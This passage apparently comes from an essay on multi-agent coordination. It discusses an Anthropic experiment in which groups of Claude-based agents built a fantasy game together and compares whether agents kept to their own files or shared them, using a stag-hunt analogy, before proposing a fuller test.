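An Anthropic experiment shows what such a test would have to add. Groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game together. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes into the shared program, but largely by keeping to their own files. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on one another's files and still got most of their changes accepted. Keeping to one's own files may be a safe but inferior convention, like hunting hare in a stag hunt. But Sonnet 5 is a different model, so its success doesn't show that Opus 4.8 agents could do the same. All the games were bad, so the results don't show that sharing files led to a better product either,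 and the verdict is undetermined. To settle it, Anthropic could score the finished games, train or prompt Opus 4.8 agents to share their files, and check whether any one of them would gain by going back to its own files.
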